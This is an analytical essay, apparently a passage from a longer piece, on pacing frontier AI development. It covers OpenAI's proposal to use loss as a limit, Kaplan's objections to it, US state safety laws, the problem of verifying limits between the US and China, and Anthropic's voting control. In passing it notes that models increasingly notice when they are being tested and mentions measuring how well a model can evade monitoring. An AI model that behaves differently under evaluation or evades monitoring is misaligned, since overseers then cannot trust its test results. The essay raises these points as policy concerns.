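OpenAI suggests perplexity as a yardstick. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and a lower figure is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record on loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity. Loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and is now below 0.8. Pachocki argued that tests of particular skills soon become too easy, while loss stays informative.

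In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own figures four days after Altman and Brockman's proposal and offered to collaborate. But he argued that loss would make a poor limit by itself, because it measures only the first stage of training and misses whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives his comparison of two OpenAI models. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902), but it also scored lower on Anthropic's general measure of capability (137 against 149). A limit of 0.89 would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

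Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. The third is that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of teaching models to behave badly. In automated tests, Anthropic's larger recent models misbehaved less than its smaller ones, which somewhat supports the idea that the first stage of training isn't the main danger. But Kaplan cautions that models have become better at noticing when someone is testing them.

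Any vicarious selector that works from partial information has these faults, and the pressure to exploit them would grow once a limit began to cost companies money. Kaplan would add measures of a finished model's capability, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up research. He also favours resident outside auditors and a delay before a company uses a new model to build the next. This combination would be harder for a developer to cheat on, but also harder for rivals to agree on. There is little to cheat on yet, because Pachocki proposed no first limit or date, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out. Microsoft's AI chief added that different laboratories' scores aren't directly comparable.

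Pachocki admitted that publishing the figures gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. In the race model, that could raise the danger by showing two teams that they are close. If there were an enforceable limit, the same figures would help each company check that the other had stopped. The order therefore matters, and so far companies have published their positions before agreeing on any limit.

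The American Conservative objects that "pacing" would create a cartel, since large companies could afford to follow the rules and newcomers could not. The objection has some force, because in most versions of the race model, fewer teams means less danger. Part of the gain in safety would therefore come from the loss of competitors that critics of monopoly fear. Rules that applied only above a high capability threshold would reduce this conflict, because newcomers could compete below it.

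Developers can also act alone. Anthropic says it has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* replies that no outsider saw the original date or can verify the new one. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent on the day this became news. The company was also joining an index that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay, but they plainly didn't punish it severely.

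Amodei hopes that competition can reward caution. He has asked recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi likes this but notes that Anthropic's strategy also encourages others to race towards superintelligence. Amodei's method can work only for practices that recruits or customers can see and care about.

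### Laws that bind several developers

A voluntary limit doesn't bind developers who refuse to join. For this reason, Amodei argues that regulating every American frontier developer would work best, and three states have passed laws that set common duties for large developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers, a trade publication. A similar Illinois law takes effect the same month. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

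These laws change what competition rewards, but only in the areas they cover. Large developers can't gain on each other by keeping their frameworks secret, but they can still gain by writing weaker ones, because a duty to publish a framework doesn't determine how strict it must be. Even a framework that lets a company lower its safeguards when a rival is careless can satisfy that duty.

The penalties are also small. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, and OpenAI reportedly took in that much revenue about every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The publicity, or the loss of customers who need a supplier that obeys the law, would probably hurt a developer more. Audits may matter more than fines, since they could give companies some reason to believe what their rivals report.

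Anthropic's latest proposal gives a rough idea of what a company will do alone and what it will do if others must do the same. According to techtrenches.dev, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making future models more capable, and it wants Congress to make every frontier laboratory wait 60 to 90 days. This is consistent with a company that would be more careful if its rivals had to be. But Amodei thinks AI may soon be able to build its own successor, so he may instead want a longer delay for later models because they will be more dangerous.

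### Verification between states

American states cannot bind a laboratory in Beijing, so Amodei's September essay proposed coordination with China in four stages, from a ban on using AI to make biological weapons up to a full pause. *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, an opinion article in the New Indian Express, doubts that anyone could verify the later stages. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where other countries could not reliably detect them. The American and Soviet arms agreements that Amodei took as a model limited missiles, which satellites could count. A data centre training a more powerful AI looks from outside much like one answering users' questions.

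That is a serious problem for any limit on the speed of progress. Limits on more visible things, such as large data centres, would be easier to check, though Amodei concedes that developers might find ways around them. Governments could also admit inspectors, as he wants laboratories to admit resident evaluators, but they would have to trust the inspectors not to steal anything.

The article also describes a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. The model has four possible outcomes: both countries pause willingly, both race, both want to pause but fear that the other will cheat, or the leader pauses while the other tries to catch up. Verification matters most when both want to pause but fear cheating, and would do little if both governments think winning is worth the risk. When only the leader pauses, the model implies that the other country stops racing when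 it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, not when it has fewer chips. If so, sharing evidence about dangerous incidents with Beijing could do more than export controls, but Amodei's essay gives such sharing only one sentence.

Verification can also correct a false alarm. In 1961, without any agreement, the United States lowered its estimate of Soviet missiles after its satellites showed there were fewer than it had thought. Inspection would help to show whether China is racing to build superintelligence, which Ó hÉigeartaigh argues it isn't, but inspection alone wouldn't end a real race between the two countries.

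### What voting control can protect

A company can also try to protect itself from its investors. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, Fortune reported that public shareholders would have almost no control. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic's stock, elects a majority of the board. A single share, which the seven founders hold through a company, carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything else.

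This removes one way competition could select against a careful leader. Investors who expect a cautious company to fall behind may want to replace the person in charge, but Anthropic's shareholders can't easily do that. They can still sell their shares, and if enough of them do, the company will find it harder to raise money for data centres. Customers can also leave for a better model, and researchers for a better-paid job. OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Altman in 2023, but it reinstated him when employees threatened to go to Microsoft.

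The founders' control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's powers have no end date but can be amended. While they last, these arrangements protect the founders and trustees from shareholder pressure for either more or less caution. They don't protect the company from a mistaken forecast about its rivals, because the founders and trustees may believe that forecast themselves.
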